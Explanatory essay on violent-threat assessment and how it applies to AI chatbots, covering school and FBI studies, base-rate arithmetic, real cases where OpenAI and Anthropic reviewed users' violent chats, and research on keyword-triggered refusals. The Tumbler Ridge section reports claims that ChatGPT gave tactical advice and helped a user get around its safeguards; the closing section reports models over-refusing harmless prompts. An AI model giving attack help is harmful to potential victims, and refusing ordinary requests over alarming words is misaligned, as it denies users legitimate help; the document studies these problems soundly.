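The researchers found no profile of an attacker. The 83 people they studied were aged 16 to 73, almost half had attended college, and few had been arrested for violent crime. More than half had suffered a major setback in the previous year, but so have many people who never hurt anyone. Motives also vary between periods. Several of the earlier attackers had wanted fame, but Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* describes a follow-up study of 56 attacks, which found almost no sign of that wish.

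### The steps of an assessment

Fein and colleagues began their guide with a case that shows why assessors need a procedure. In April 1993, a young man at an anti-abortion protest near Boston angrily told its leader that the killer of an abortion doctor was a hero. She alerted a police officer the same day. In December 1994, a gunman killed two people and wounded five at two clinics in the area, and prosecutors charged the man she had reported, John Salvi. Many people praise a killer without ever copying him, and police at the time had no clear method for finding out whether someone was likely to act.

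The method that Fein and colleagues proposed has five main steps:

1. Gather facts from several sources. Assessors read what the person has written or collected, check police, court and medical records, and talk to relatives, colleagues, neighbours and earlier victims. They also find out how exposed the possible target is.
2. Decide whether to interview the person, and what the interview is for.
3. Judge the direction of movement. Assessors look first for conduct that fits an attack, such as an interest in particular targets or practice with a weapon. They then ask whether the person is moving towards an attack or away from one, and what might change that.
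4. Manage the case. The aim is to make violence seem a less attractive option, perhaps through treatment, help with a job, support from relatives or, in some cases, prosecution.
5. Reassess, and close the case only when the person has moved well away from violence. Before closing it, assessors ask what could bring the danger back.

At every major stage, they write down their reasoning and consult someone else, because even good investigators can miss something obvious.

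Fein and colleagues recommend that interviewers show an interest in the person's life without being unduly friendly or harsh. This lets the person tell their story and shows them that somebody has noticed their behaviour. But an interview can make matters worse. An admirer who has written one love letter to a celebrity might lose interest if left alone, but a visit from an investigator could revive it. A suicidal man who is stalking his former partner might conclude from an interview that he is running out of time.

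An assistant has to take these steps in a different order because it is already interviewing the user when it first has reason for concern, and it has gathered no facts from anyone else. The advice against being unduly friendly or harsh still applies, so an assistant should not flatter an angry user or respond to the first violent sentence with a stern refusal.

### Transient and substantive threats

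Schools had to adapt the method because children often threaten each other. From 2001, the psychologist Dewey Cornell and his colleagues at the University of Virginia developed guidelines that sort threats into two kinds, transient and substantive. *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (Cornell, 2019) defines a transient threat as one that reflects no genuine intent to harm. It may be a joke, a boast during a game or a burst of anger. A substantive threat carries a serious risk of harm. If a student threatens to stab a classmate and has a knife in her bag, the threat is probably substantive.

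A school team works through up to five steps. It first establishes exactly what the student said and in what circumstances, normally by talking to the student, the intended victim and any witnesses. If nothing suggests an intent to harm, the team decides there was no threat, although the student's anger may still need attention.

Next, the team tries to resolve the threat as transient, which it can do if the student takes the words back or gives a convincing explanation or apology. If the team is still unsure, it treats the threat as substantive.

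In the third step, the team protects people by warning the intended victim and the parents and looking for a way to settle the conflict. The process usually ends here if the threat was to hit or fight somebody. If the threat was to kill, rape or cause very serious injury with a weapon, there is a fourth step, in which a mental health professional sees the student, the police look for signs of planning, and the team writes a safety plan. In the fifth step, the team carries out the plan, stays in contact with the student and revises the plan if it isn't working.

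Under these guidelines, assessors tell venting from intent in large part by what the person says and does after the alarming words. The angry employee might write a minute later that he would never touch his manager and just can't face Monday. A school team looks for this kind of retraction and can compare it with what witnesses heard and how the student behaves the next day, while an assistant can only read it.

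### How often people carry out their threats

Larger studies of school threats have found much higher rates of attack than early research did. According to the University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research*, teams in 35 schools resolved 70% of 188 threats as transient, and the principals later knew of none that a student had carried out. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 14,000 cases in Florida and found that about one in nine led to an attack. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of outcomes in schools, gives similar or higher figures for some other samples.

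| Sample | Cases | Threats attempted or carried out |
|---|---|---|
| First Virginia field test | 188 | None known to principals |
| Memphis, cases that principals thought deserved long suspensions | 209 | None detected |
| Randomized trial in one school district | 201 | 7 carried out (3.5%) |
| Virginia, 339 schools | 844 | 2.5% attempted |
| A further small study | 621 | 17% attempted |
| Florida, 1,692 schools | 14,126 | 10.9% led to an attack |

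Different definitions and record-keeping probably explain much of this range. Most of the attacks were minor. In another large sample, from 166 schools in five states, students carried out 177 attacks. Of these, 102 injured nobody and seven caused serious injury. The Florida cases included 38 serious injuries.

The teams' classifications predicted which threats were more likely to lead to attempted violence. In the two large studies that Daviess reviews, students attempted violence after 7% to 8% of transient threats, 22% to 33% of serious substantive threats and 29% to 30% of very serious ones. Substantive threats were about four times as likely as transient ones to lead to an attempt. An earlier study of 844 cases put the figure at 36 times, but that estimate was much less certain because only about 21 of the threats led to an attempt.

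Transient threats still account for a good share of the violence because there are so many of them. If 70 of every 100 threats are transient, as in the first field test, about five of those 70 will lead to an attempt, compared with nine of the other 30. Some of the five students may have meant the threat all along, and others may have become angrier after the team closed the case. Daviess recommends that teams reassess transient cases when new information appears.

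About 70% of the very serious threats led to no attempt. Some of these may have been false alarms, and in others the team's response may have prevented an attack. Staff also pay closer attention to students who make such threats, so they may notice incidents they would miss with other students.

Only a controlled experiment could show whether the method itself prevents violence, and the one randomized trial was too small to do so. *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) describes the trial, in which 20 of a district's 40 schools received training while the other 20 waited a year. In that year 201 students made threats, 100 in the trained schools and 101 in the others.

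| What happened to students who made threats | Trained schools | Waiting schools |
|---|---|---|
| Received counselling | 56% | 25% |
| Parents came to a meeting | 75% | 55% |
| Long suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Moved to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

Only seven students carried out their threats, so the researchers did not compare violence between the two groups. The trial is good evidence that schools can respond to threats with more help and less punishment, but it cannot show whether doing so makes anyone safer. The wider evidence on punishment is mixed. A 2025 survey of 121 Californian high schools, which Daviess cites, found that greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions. Cornell and his colleagues did much of the favourable research on their own guidelines.

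When raters classified 148 threats from written case narratives, they agreed on whether a threat was transient or substantive only 70% of the time. The narratives described the circumstances as well as the words, so they probably contained more information than a typical chat does. An assistant that has only the chat will therefore often be unsure which kind of threat it is reading.

### Leakage, fixation and other warning behaviours

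For adults who may be planning ideologically motivated violence, many assessors use the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, which the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed. It lists 18 signs. An assessor marks each one as present, absent or unknown, then uses professional judgment to decide what they mean together. Ten of the signs concern a person's background, such as a personal grievance, a thwarted career or a mental disorder. The other eight are warning behaviours, which assessors associate more closely with an approaching attack:

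- **Pathway:** researching, planning, preparing or beginning an attack.
- **Fixation:** a preoccupation that crowds out the rest of life.
- **Identification:** wanting to be a kind of warrior, or modelling oneself on earlier attackers.
- **Novel aggression:** a first act of violence, separate from any planned attack, which may be a test of the person's own ability.
- **Energy burst:** a marked increase in activity connected with the target.
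- **Leakage:** telling a third party, directly or by hints, of an intention to do harm.
- **Last resort:** a belief that time is running out and only violence is left.
- **Directly communicated threat:** a threat made to the target or to the police.

A Humintell training handout (2024) counts a decline in work or relationships as part of fixation. An enthusiast who talks to an assistant about power networks every evening but has a steady job and sees friends at the weekend does not meet that definition. The chat log shows the repetition but may not mention the job or the friends.

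Leakage is common before attacks. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), an FBI study, used police files to examine 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Thirty-five of them (56%) had leaked their intent, including seven of the eight who were under 18. On average, each had shown between four and five kinds of behaviour that worried somebody. Of those whose planning time the FBI could establish, about three-quarters had planned for a week or longer, so there was often time to intervene.

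The FBI also recorded how other people noticed the worrying behaviour. Of the shooters, 95% caused concern through something they said aloud and 86% through something they did, but only 27% through writing and 16% online. Just three had made a threat in writing or electronically. An assistant reads only text, where these shooters showed the fewest signs. However, the attacks all took place before 2014, and people now type much that they would once have said aloud or kept to themselves.

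Silver and colleagues left out attacks that seemed spontaneous, and cases where the police files contained too little about the shooter's life. Their sample therefore over-represents people who planned and who left evidence behind.

Earlier FBI and Secret Service studies of school shootings similarly found that almost all the students who attacked their schools had told other students of their intentions, according to Cornell. The FBI also identified several potential shootings that the authorities had prevented after students reported a threat. These cases suggest that leakage is worth taking seriously, although some of them might not have ended in an attack.

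### What studies of attackers leave out

Researchers who sample only attackers can count how many gave a warning sign, but not how many harmless people gave the same sign. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they made almost no comparisons with the general population, and they warn readers not to use the behaviours as a checklist or to predict who will become violent.

The value of leaked intent as a warning sign depends on how often harmless people say things that sound just as alarming. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million is planning a shooting and that 56% of such people leak their intent. If one harmless person in 100 says something equally alarming, there will be about 18,000 false alarms for every real warning. If only one in 10,000 does, there will be about 180. The 56% comes from the FBI study, which gives no way to choose between the rates of one in 100 and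 one in 10,000. The rate of false alarms may be especially high among chatbot users, who write thrillers, play characters and ask about films.

The school studies are more useful here because they start with everyone who came to a team's attention and record what happened next. But teams hear about only a minority of threats. In a survey of 3,756 high school students that Cornell and Lovegrove cite, 12% said someone had threatened them at school in the past 30 days, and school authorities learned of only 26% of these threats. A school team would probably dismiss the film-goer's question at the first step, so people who merely wonder how an attack would work are largely missing from the studies, and the 10% rate of attempted violence cannot be applied to them.

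### Language models as assessors

Some assessors have begun to test whether a language model can assess a case file as well as a person can. In *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o a short guide to TRAP-18 and a 2,850-word account of a real, anonymized case. The model took less than two minutes to assess the case, while two trained people took three hours and two and a half hours.

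All three agreed on all eight warning behaviours, finding fixation, leakage and a direct threat but no sign of the other five. They agreed less on the ten items about the man's background, but the two experts also disagreed with each other on two of those. One, for example, thought he had failed to form a lasting intimate relationship, while the other gave more weight to his four marriages.

The model was less consistent when the researchers repeated the exercise. In three of five further runs, it differed from the experts on one of the eight warning behaviours. It missed the fixation in one run, wrongly found identification in another, and in a third wrongly concluded that the man saw violence as a last resort. The researchers had asked for a setting that reduces random variation, but they suspected the model had not applied it.

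The study covered a single case, and Meloy, a co-author, earns income from TRAP-18. Newer models may also be more consistent. The greater limitation for chatbots is that the model received a file in which somebody had already gathered facts about the man's marriages, work and past conduct. Gathering those facts is the slowest part of an assessment, and an assistant cannot do it. Acklin and colleagues conclude that a human threat assessment team should check such results until several studies have shown them to be reliable and valid.

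OpenAI reports that it has drawn on expert advice to help ChatGPT recognize subtle warning signs in long conversations. dpsorg's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes simulated chats that glorify or justify extremist attacks. Its reviewers include practitioners who work with people leaving violent extremism. Their experience should make the scenarios more realistic, but because the users are simulated, no one can check their later behavior to see whether an apparent warning sign reflected real intent.

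### What a chat can show about the four users

An assistant can use some of the assessors' questions even though it lacks most of their sources. The table applies the method to the four people who asked why nobody attacks the power grid.

| User | What the chat shows | What it cannot show | One question that might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The curious film-goer | Interest in a film and in blackouts, with no warning behaviour | Almost everything else, but there is no reason to look for it | None needed |
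| The angry employee | A grievance and violent words, which could be venting or leakage | Access to weapons, any history of violence, whether colleagues are afraid | "What do you want to do about the job?" |
| The user who names an installation and a date | Possible leakage, and possible research or planning | Whether the user has been there, has made preparations or is writing a novel | "What happens on that date?" |
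| The user who returns every night | Repetition, which could be a hobby or fixation | Whether work, sleep and friendships have suffered, and what relatives have noticed | "How is everything else going?" |

The employee's answer could show whether he still sees other ways out. He is probably not treating violence as a last resort if he talks about finding a new job or complaining to head office. But if he says that it will all be over by Friday, he needs a much more serious response, which includes asking him directly whether he plans to hurt himself or anyone else.

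When a user comes back every night to speculate about attacking the power grid, the assistant can learn more by asking about the rest of their life than by asking another question about the grid. The user might mention a holiday with friends, or might say that they have stopped going to work and can think of nothing else. Stopping work and being preoccupied would not prove violent intent, since depression can have the same effect, but they would be a good reason to suggest talking to somebody.

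An assessor would compare these answers with records and other people's accounts. In the FBI study, an average of three groups of people, such as relatives, friends and co-workers, had noticed something worrying about each shooter. An assistant learns what such people said only if the user mentions it.

An assistant also has no colleague to consult before it replies, and it often can't correct a mistake later because it may never hear from a worrying user again. Even a team that can do both can fail. In 2013 a high school student in Colorado killed another student and himself after a school team had rated him a low-level risk. According to Daviess, the team had not considered all the available information and had not followed up enough on its safety plan. An assistant would usually have less information than that team had.

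However, an AI assistant may receive information that nobody else does. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, which summarizes a policy report on violent planning, notes that chatbots may encounter private signs of planning before anyone has made a public threat. Many of the attackers whom the Secret Service studied had confided in a friend or a diary, and people can use a chatbot as either. People who knew the shooters in the FBI study often kept their worries to themselves. In 54% of cases somebody noticed a worrying behaviour and did nothing, and nobody reported leakage to the police. Silver and colleagues suggest that people stay silent out of loyalty, disbelief and fear of the consequences.

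The school guidelines sensibly advise taking precautions in uncertain cases without assuming guilt. A team that cannot decide whether a threat is transient protects the possible victim and keeps working with the student, and it seldom involves the courts or police. In two large studies that Daviess cites, only 1% and 1.8% of cases led to law enforcement action. An assistant that is unsure about the employee can also take precautions without assuming guilt. It can encourage him to tell a friend or relative how angry he is, because they can see how he behaves offline and check on him the next day.

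## What chat records showed in real cases

In three recent cases, a company's staff read violent messages a user had sent to an assistant and had to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI's reviewers decided against it in June 2025, and eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In the other two cases, OpenAI and Anthropic reported the users, and officers in Florida arrested them. Neither user is known to have physically attacked anyone.

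### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to contact the police. They banned the account but did not contact the police. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about AI companies reporting their users, says that more than ten employees took part in the review.

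The attack happened in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police alleged that the 18-year-old suspect killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life. Five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school.

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral at the time. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed the account, and the company found it only after the attacker's name became public.

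In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were extracts from the attacker's conversations. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. The magazine said that OpenAI had closed the first account because the user sought advice about mass killings at a well-known real place. It also said that ChatGPT then gave her tactical advice, and that on the second account it helped her get around its own safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to the news agency's questions about the magazine's article. Solomon's office said he had not known of the conversations described in it, and the Canadian police would say only that every company they had asked for records had complied.

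OpenAI's staff saw enough warning signs in June 2025 to ban the user. If Mother Jones is right, they may also have seen the name of a real target, though not the one she later attacked. The attack was still eight months away, so a reviewer who applied the word "imminent" literally would have been correct to reject the referral. The rule may therefore have been a bigger problem than how staff read the chats. In the FBI's study of active shooters, most of those whose planning time was known had planned for at least a week, so a rule that covers only the last few days before an attack will miss people who are still preparing.

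The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. The public does not know how many other accounts OpenAI banned for similar messages that month, or how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone. Referring all of the accounts would have been a modest precaution if there were only a handful. But if there were thousands, and only this account's owner killed people, the reviewers had no obvious way to pick it out.

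It is also hard to know whether different replies would have mattered. If the published extracts are genuine, ChatGPT gave help that supporters of all four views would want it to withhold. Without that help, the attacker might have been less capable or less confident, or might have found the same information elsewhere. The ban was OpenAI's firmest response, but it did not keep her off the service, and it left nobody responsible for finding out how she was.

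The British Columbia government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The province's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that people and companies can be held accountable for what an AI does. The police have not said whether they will seek charges.

### Darren Zhou

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026. At first he described his former girlfriend's interests, the places she often went, his jealousy of other men and his hope of getting back together. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, says his messages soon turned to raping and killing her and then killing himself. He wrote that he would kill her before the end of the month. APPSO adds that he described where he would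 wait for her and what he would do if she refused to take him back, and that he later threatened her family as well.

OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI. Federal agents passed two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, which arrested him about six days later, on 29 May. If he set his deadline in May, it was two days away when he was arrested.

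By then the officers had also visited the former girlfriend to check that she was safe. She told them that he was jealous and controlling, and that she had ended the relationship by telephone because she feared his reaction. He had kept contacting her from new numbers after she tried to block him. She had saved screenshots of many of these messages, some of them threatening, and detectives found that they matched the pattern in the chats.

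In August, Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a communications device, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026). He had faced up to 25 years in prison, but under the plea agreement he received eight years of probation and no formal felony conviction. APPSO reports that he must wear an electronic monitor for the first two years, stay away from his former girlfriend, own no guns, and complete a course on domestic violence.

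The signs in this case were plain at the time. Zhou had named a person, a deadline and a method, and a deputy who read the messages thought they showed repeated rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. His guilty plea establishes that he had stalked and threatened her, which was reason enough for the police to step in, but it does not prove that he would have killed her. His lawyer said he had no criminal record and no gun.

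The police file contained only Zhou's side of the conversation, so nobody can judge ChatGPT's part from it. A good reply might have helped while he was writing about jealousy and wanting her back. An assistant could have told him to stop contacting her and asked whether he had a friend he could talk to. But she had already tried to block him and he had carried on, so he might well have ignored a chatbot too. By the time he was setting a deadline, warning her would have been much more useful than giving him a better reply.

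### Carli Heller

The third case began with a much shorter record. On 26 September 2026, Carli Heller of Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’: Anthropic flags Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026) uses the arrest report to describe what followed. Anthropic's monitoring picked up the statements, and a human review team read them because they were so severe, then reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained Heller at home without incident.

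According to the sheriff, Heller later said she used AI like a "diary". Prosecutors charged her on 30 September under a Florida law against written threats of violence. She could receive up to 15 years in prison, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). The court scheduled her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. No outcome appears to have been made public by early December, so the accusation remains unproven.

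The reviewers could see at the time that she had named a target and claimed to have a new gun. Both are good reasons for concern, and assessors would want the police to check the claim about the gun quickly. However, the reviewers could not tell from the messages alone whether the gun existed or whether she had taken any step towards an attack. Someone furious with the local police could write the same two sentences in what she regards as a private diary.

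Her remark about a diary may also matter in court. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) notes that the Florida law covers a threat only if the writer makes it in a way that lets another person see it. Prosecutors could argue that typing into a commercial chatbot meets that condition, since the company's staff may read the conversation and in this case did. The defence could answer that she was not addressing anybody. A threat in a paper diary would probably not have reached the police unless a relative had found it.

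Nobody appears to have published Claude's side of the conversation, so what it should have replied is an open question. An assistant could have asked what had happened with the sheriff's office and whether she was thinking of hurting anyone. Her answer might have eased or increased the reviewers' concern. But the two messages were only a day apart, which left little time for such a conversation, and a reviewer who waited for one would have risked other people's lives.

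### How many flagged users would be dangerous

These three cases are known because they ended in deaths or arrests. Referrals that lead to a short talk on a doorstep and flags that a reviewer rightly dismisses rarely make the news. The cases therefore cannot show how often monitoring is accurate, which depends heavily on the base rate, the share of speculators who intend harm.

Suppose that 1.2 million people speculate about attacks to an assistant, that 12 of them mean to carry one out, and that a detector classifies 99% of each group correctly. It would flag about 12 dangerous people, but it would also wrongly flag 1% of the rest, or about 12,000 people. Only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be dangerous.

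The general formula is Bayes' rule:

Chance that a flagged person is dangerous = (*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the base rate, *s* is the share of dangerous people whom the detector flags, and *f* is the share of harmless people whom it flags by mistake. In the example, *p* is 0.00001, *s* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01, which gives 0.00099. The result is low because harmless people outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one, and the detector improves those odds only by a factor of 99.

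A second sign helps a lot if it is independent of the first, meaning that harmless people who set off one are no more likely than other harmless people to set off the other. The table assumes that each new sign also classifies 99% of the people in each group correctly.

| Signs present | Harmless people left | Dangerous people left | Chance that one of those left is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,199,988 | 12 | 1 in 100,000 |
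| One | About 12,000 | About 12 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | About 120 | About 12 | About 1 in 11 |
| Three | About 1 | About 12 | About 9 in 10 |

Signs from the same chat are seldom independent. If one model wrongly flags a novelist's murder scene, another model given the same text probably will too. If the second detector also flags nine-tenths of the harmless people the first one flagged, about 10,800 of them would remain, and still only about one in 900 flagged people would be dangerous. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as the screenshots that Zhou's former girlfriend had saved, is much more useful.

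Requiring a second sign would also exclude some dangerous people, because not all of them will show it. If only half do, the requirement would exclude six of the 12, along with most of the harmless people. A company that made no referral without outside evidence would miss attackers who had confided only in the chatbot, and companies usually have no way to look for such evidence. The police do, which is an argument for involving them before the case is certain.

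The 99% figure is generous, since raters who read fuller accounts of school threats agreed on how to classify them only 70% of the time. If the detector were right 90% of the time, it would flag about 120,000 harmless people and 11 dangerous ones. Frequent users would also be more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a disaster-film fan asks about blackouts on 30 nights, and each night carries an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%.

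Human review is supposed to remove most of these false alarms, but at ten minutes each, the 12,000 flags would take 2,000 hours to read, or roughly a year for one full-time reviewer. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. One former member felt she read people's diaries for a living. When reviewers fall behind, a company can hire more of them or raise the threshold for a flag, but a higher threshold will let more dangerous people through.

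### Jokes that reached the police

Schools have already tried automated monitoring on a large scale. In August 2025, the Associated Press reported on software, such as Gaggle, that scans what students write on school accounts and devices. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of those false alarms came from homework. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke about killing people she made in a chat with classmates, and she spent a night in a cell.

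Comparing the much better Kansas figures with one in 1,000 is misleading because school software also looks for signs of self-harm, bullying and drug use, which are far more common than planned attacks. A system that searched only for future attackers would be wrong much more often.

A retraction may not prevent an arrest either. On 30 October 2026, police in Daytona Beach, Florida, arrested a 15-year-old girl who had allegedly typed "how to kill the president" and "im just kidding" on a school laptop (Frigerio, 2026, *Florida teen arrested for typing 'how to kill the president'*). A school threat assessment team might well have treated the words as a transient threat. Police may have had other information about her, but the two phrases by themselves are weak evidence of a plan.

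People can treat a joke as a threat without any software. In January 2010, snow closed Robin Hood Airport in northern England, where Paul Chambers was due to catch a flight. He joked on Twitter that he would blow the airport "sky high" if it did not sort itself out in a little over a week. An airport manager found the message several days later. The airport's security staff graded the threat as not credible but passed it on, as their procedure required, and the police arrested Chambers at work. A court convicted him of sending a menacing message, and he lost his job. The High Court quashed the conviction in July 2012.

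In what became known as the Twitter joke trial, several of the people who handled the message did not believe it. A police officer recorded during the investigation that it looked like a foolish joke for Chambers's friends. Yet each person who handled it could pass the case on and leave somebody else to stop it. An AI company's reviewers could do the same, especially if they expect the police to sort the jokes from the threats while the police assume the company already has.

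### OpenAI's criteria for contacting the police

Before Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had said publicly that when its systems detected a user planning to harm others, a human reviewer would read the conversation and could report the user if the threat was imminent, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. O'Leary later explained that, in practice, staff looked for planning that was both credible and imminent.

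OpenAI has since loosened the rule to allow for incomplete plans, and outside specialists in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it found it today. She dated the specialists' work to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so some of it probably began after the ban but before the attack.

The new rule still uses "imminent", as OpenAI confirmed in April 2026. If the company would now refer an account whose owner attacked eight months later, it must be reading "imminent" loosely, or giving more weight to how serious the danger is than to how soon it might come. The change is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder for users to understand and for outsiders to check.

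| | Before Tumbler Ridge | After |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers look for | Credible and imminent planning | An imminent and credible risk, even if the plan is incomplete |
| Help with difficult cases | Less clear | Specialists in mental health and behaviour |
| Contact with Canadian police | After the attack | A promised direct contact |
| The account banned in June 2025 | No referral | OpenAI says it would make one |

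The rule covers only danger to other people. APPSO reports that OpenAI currently directs users who discuss suicide or self-harm to crisis lines and does not refer them to the police, because it considers those conversations especially private. Some cases involve a risk both to others and to the user. Zhou, for example, wrote about killing his former girlfriend and then himself.

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is hard to interpret. Rijo noted that the company gave no baseline for comparison, and Bot Mutiny noted that it gave no breakdown. The number could reflect the looser rule, better detection, more users or more violent conversations. It also doesn't show how accurate the referrals were, because OpenAI has not said how many of the people referred were planning an attack, how many were venting and how many the police never found. According to O'Leary's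 letter, OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it referred roughly one user in a million, or fewer, during the quarter. Most people who speculate about attacks are therefore very unlikely to hear from the police.

Apart from OpenAI's referrals to the police, the authorities also approach the company with requests of their own. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies. OpenAI's policy for government agencies (2026) allows it to disclose data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI seems to refer far more emergencies to the police than the police bring to it, although the figures for referrals and requests cover different periods.

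American law leaves much of this to the companies. According to a University of Minnesota analysis cited by APPSO, the Stored Communications Act allows a company to disclose data voluntarily in an emergency but does not require any particular safety measures. Anthropic can therefore set a different standard from OpenAI. Constantin reports that Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Damage to a building could meet that standard even if nobody was likely to be hurt.

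Psychotherapists in California have worked under a clearer duty since the 1970s. A patient told his therapist that he planned to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist informed the police but did not warn her, and the patient killed her. The state's Supreme Court later held that a therapist who has good reason to believe a patient will seriously harm an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. APPSO finds no comparable ruling for chatbots. The comparison also has limits, because a reviewer at an AI company has only a transcript, while a therapist has met the patient, usually knows some of their history and can ask another question before acting.

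Lawsuits may now push companies to report too many people. OpenAI faces claims over the person it did not report at Tumbler Ridge, but if it reports a novelist by mistake, most of the burden falls on the novelist and the local police. A company trying to avoid blame could lower its threshold for reporting every year without making anybody safer, and the public would see only that referrals were rising.

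### Why a mistaken referral costs more than a mistaken reply

An assistant that wrongly gives the film-goer a guarded answer may waste a minute of his or her time. If a company wrongly reports the angry employee, officers may come to his home, question his family or arrest him, and he can't undo that with another message. Chambers needed more than two years and an appeal to the High Court to clear his name, and the girl in Tennessee spent a night in a cell.

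In the base-rate calculation, there are about 1,000 harmless people for every dangerous one after one sign. Asking all of them what is going on, while withholding details about any real target, inconveniences each person very little and might help the dangerous one. Sending the police to all of them would mean about 1,000 needless visits. After two independent signs, the ratio falls to about ten to one, and the case for calling the police is far stronger.

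Some people would accept 1,000 needless visits to save a life, which could be reasonable if visiting the dangerous person would prevent the attack. But officers might find a polite young man who has committed no crime, and leave. They would also have less time for people like Zhou's former girlfriend, about whom the evidence was much better. A few of the visits would go badly, because a frightened or mentally ill person may react unpredictably to armed officers at the door.

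Still, a missed referral can do far more harm than a mistaken one, as Tumbler Ridge may have shown. It is sensible for the assistant to become careful on weak evidence, and for the company to look for stronger evidence before it calls the police. OpenAI's October 2026 limits on replies after warning signs apply this approach to the assistant. The company's search for evidence must allow for urgency, because Anthropic's reviewers could hardly have spent a week considering Heller's messages if they believed she had just obtained a gun.

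A company can also reduce the harm of a mistaken referral by sending the police better information. It could say whether it is requesting a welfare check or reporting a likely crime, and what its reviewers do not know. It should include the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. The officers who read Zhou's file saw only what he had typed. In a less obvious case, a reader with half the conversation could mistake one player's lines in an interactive story for a plan, or miss that the assistant had suggested the violence first.

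## How the judgment can be trained

Even if a company decides exactly how its assistant should respond to the film-goer and the angry employee, the assistant may respond differently. Developers shape its behaviour mostly through examples and scores. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model good replies to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader (usually another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

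### Why refuse-or-comply labels teach a model to react to words

The simplest safety training labels every prompt either "refuse" or "comply". The label doesn't identify which part of a prompt made it harmful. If nearly every training prompt containing "attack" or "bomb" is labelled "refuse", the model can score almost perfectly by reacting to the word, which is easier to learn than judging what the user wants. It may then refuse to answer a thriller viewer who asks why nobody attacks the power grid.

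Harmless phrases can also come to trigger refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to remove only the harmful part of harmful requests. For example, a question about stealing documents from an office became one about retrieving them legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After the researchers trained it only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all of the cleaned-up ones.

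Adding harmless examples to the training helps most if they resemble the harmful ones. When the researchers added about 22,000 ordinary instructions, the model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. When they added just 248 cleaned-up requests instead, it refused 1%. However, with the smaller set the model complied with 8% of the harmful requests in one test, up from 1%, and still refused 59% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

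A single word can make a model much more likely to refuse. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one unrelated alarming word to risky requests that eight models had previously answered, and refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. For one model, they also ranked 71,583 words by how far each moved its internal state towards refusal. "Bomb" ranked above 97% of the words when added to harmless prompts that the model already tended to refuse, but above only 70% when added to plainly innocent ones. The surrounding text therefore matters too, but it doesn't always protect an innocent user. Adding the ten strongest words to innocent prompts that the model almost never refused raised refusals by 37 percentage points.

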